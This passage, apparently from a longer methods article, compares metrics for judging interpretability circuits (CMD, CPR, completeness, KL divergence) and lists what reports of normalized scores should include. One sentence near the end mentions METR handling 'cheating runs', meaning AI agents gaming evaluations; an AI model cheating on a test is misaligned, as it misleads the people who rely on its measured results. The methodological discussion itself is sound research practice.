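The method that underestimates B gets a better CMD than the one that measures every component correctly, so the objection holds for comparisons between search methods. It is weaker against using CMD to describe a circuit, because a circuit with only A and B does behave very differently from the full model, however accurate the method that chose it.

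CPR has the opposite weakness. A method gets the highest CPR by identifying B as negative and then leaving it out as long as possible, so a reader learns little from a high CPR about how the whole model works. The choice of metric also affects how the method proposed by Edin and colleagues compares with other methods. Its CPR averaged 2.13, with a maximum of 3.54, while EAP-IG's averaged 1.56, but the two methods were about equal on CMD. Edin and colleagues published both sets of results.

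Different methods led on each metric, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* concludes that there was no clear winner. A combination of four search methods had the strongest CPR results. A team that discarded connections whose sign varied between samples of the data did especially well on CMD. This team also compromised between the two selection rules by reserving a fixed share of each circuit for positive connections and choosing the rest by size.

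On the "John and Mary" task with GPT-2 small, all five submitted methods in the results had a CMD of 0.02 or 0.03, while their CPRs ranged from 1.89 to 2.43. CMD can't go below 0, so it was close to saturation. The differences in CPR were between large overshoots and matter only to someone who wants the circuit to outperform the model.

Another approach is to keep faithfulness and add a second test. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also measures completeness, which applies the faithfulness formula to everything outside the circuit. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. In the four-component example, a circuit of A, C and D has a faithfulness of 1.67 and a completeness of −0.67, and the negative value shows that a component is missing. A completeness near 0 is weaker evidence that the circuit is complete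 because, as Mueller and colleagues warn, removing only part of a circuit may be enough to destroy performance.

### Distances that cannot overshoot

Researchers can avoid overshoots altogether by measuring the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's. Unlike the logit difference, KL divergence covers every possible next token, but it doesn't show the direction of an error. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and gives the right one a probability of 80%:

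| | Probability of right answer | KL divergence from the model | Logit difference / model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 80% | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit 1 | 90% | 0.044 | 1.58 |
| Circuit 2 | 67% | 0.044 | 0.50 |

The circuits are equally good by KL divergence. The last column shows that the first is probably missing something that opposes the right answer, while the second is missing something that supports it. A researcher who saw only the KL divergence would not know which to look for. KL divergence can also rank the worse of two circuits first, so its comparisons can be wrong even though it produces no strange values.

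Distances are biased in a similar way to clipped scores, because errors in both directions count as positive. If a circuit matches the model exactly but each faithfulness measurement has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, its CMD will average about 0.08 instead of 0. A researcher can estimate this baseline by measuring how much faithfulness varies between samples of prompts.

### What a report should contain

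Clipping and distance measures do little harm if readers can also get the original numbers. For a normalized score, a report needs four things:

| Item | What to include |
|---|---|
| Raw values | The measurement before normalization, with the number of prompts, questions or runs |
| Both anchors | Their raw values and how the researchers obtained them, such as the type of ablation or the training of the strong model |
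| Spread | An interval that includes uncertainty in the anchors, the quartiles of individual results, and the share below 0 and above 1 |
| Rule for exclusions | The exact criterion, when the researchers chose it, how many cases it removed, and the result without it |

The raw values distinguish results that look identical after normalization. With a lower anchor of 0, a faithfulness of 1.5 could mean that the circuit's logit difference is 4.5 and the full model's is 3, or that the circuit's is 0.15 and the full model's is 0.1. The second result is much more likely to be noise. Researchers who test circuits of many sizes should publish the faithfulness curve, because the same CPR can come from a close match or from errors that cancel.

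Researchers should choose the exclusion rule before they see the scores. If they find a problem only afterwards, they can report the result under each reasonable rule, as METR did with its three treatments of cheating runs. For the method with five PGRs, a short report could read: "Median 0.5, mean 0.5, range −0.6 to 1.7; one task below 0 and one above 1; no exclusions." A table beside it would give the raw accuracies for each task.
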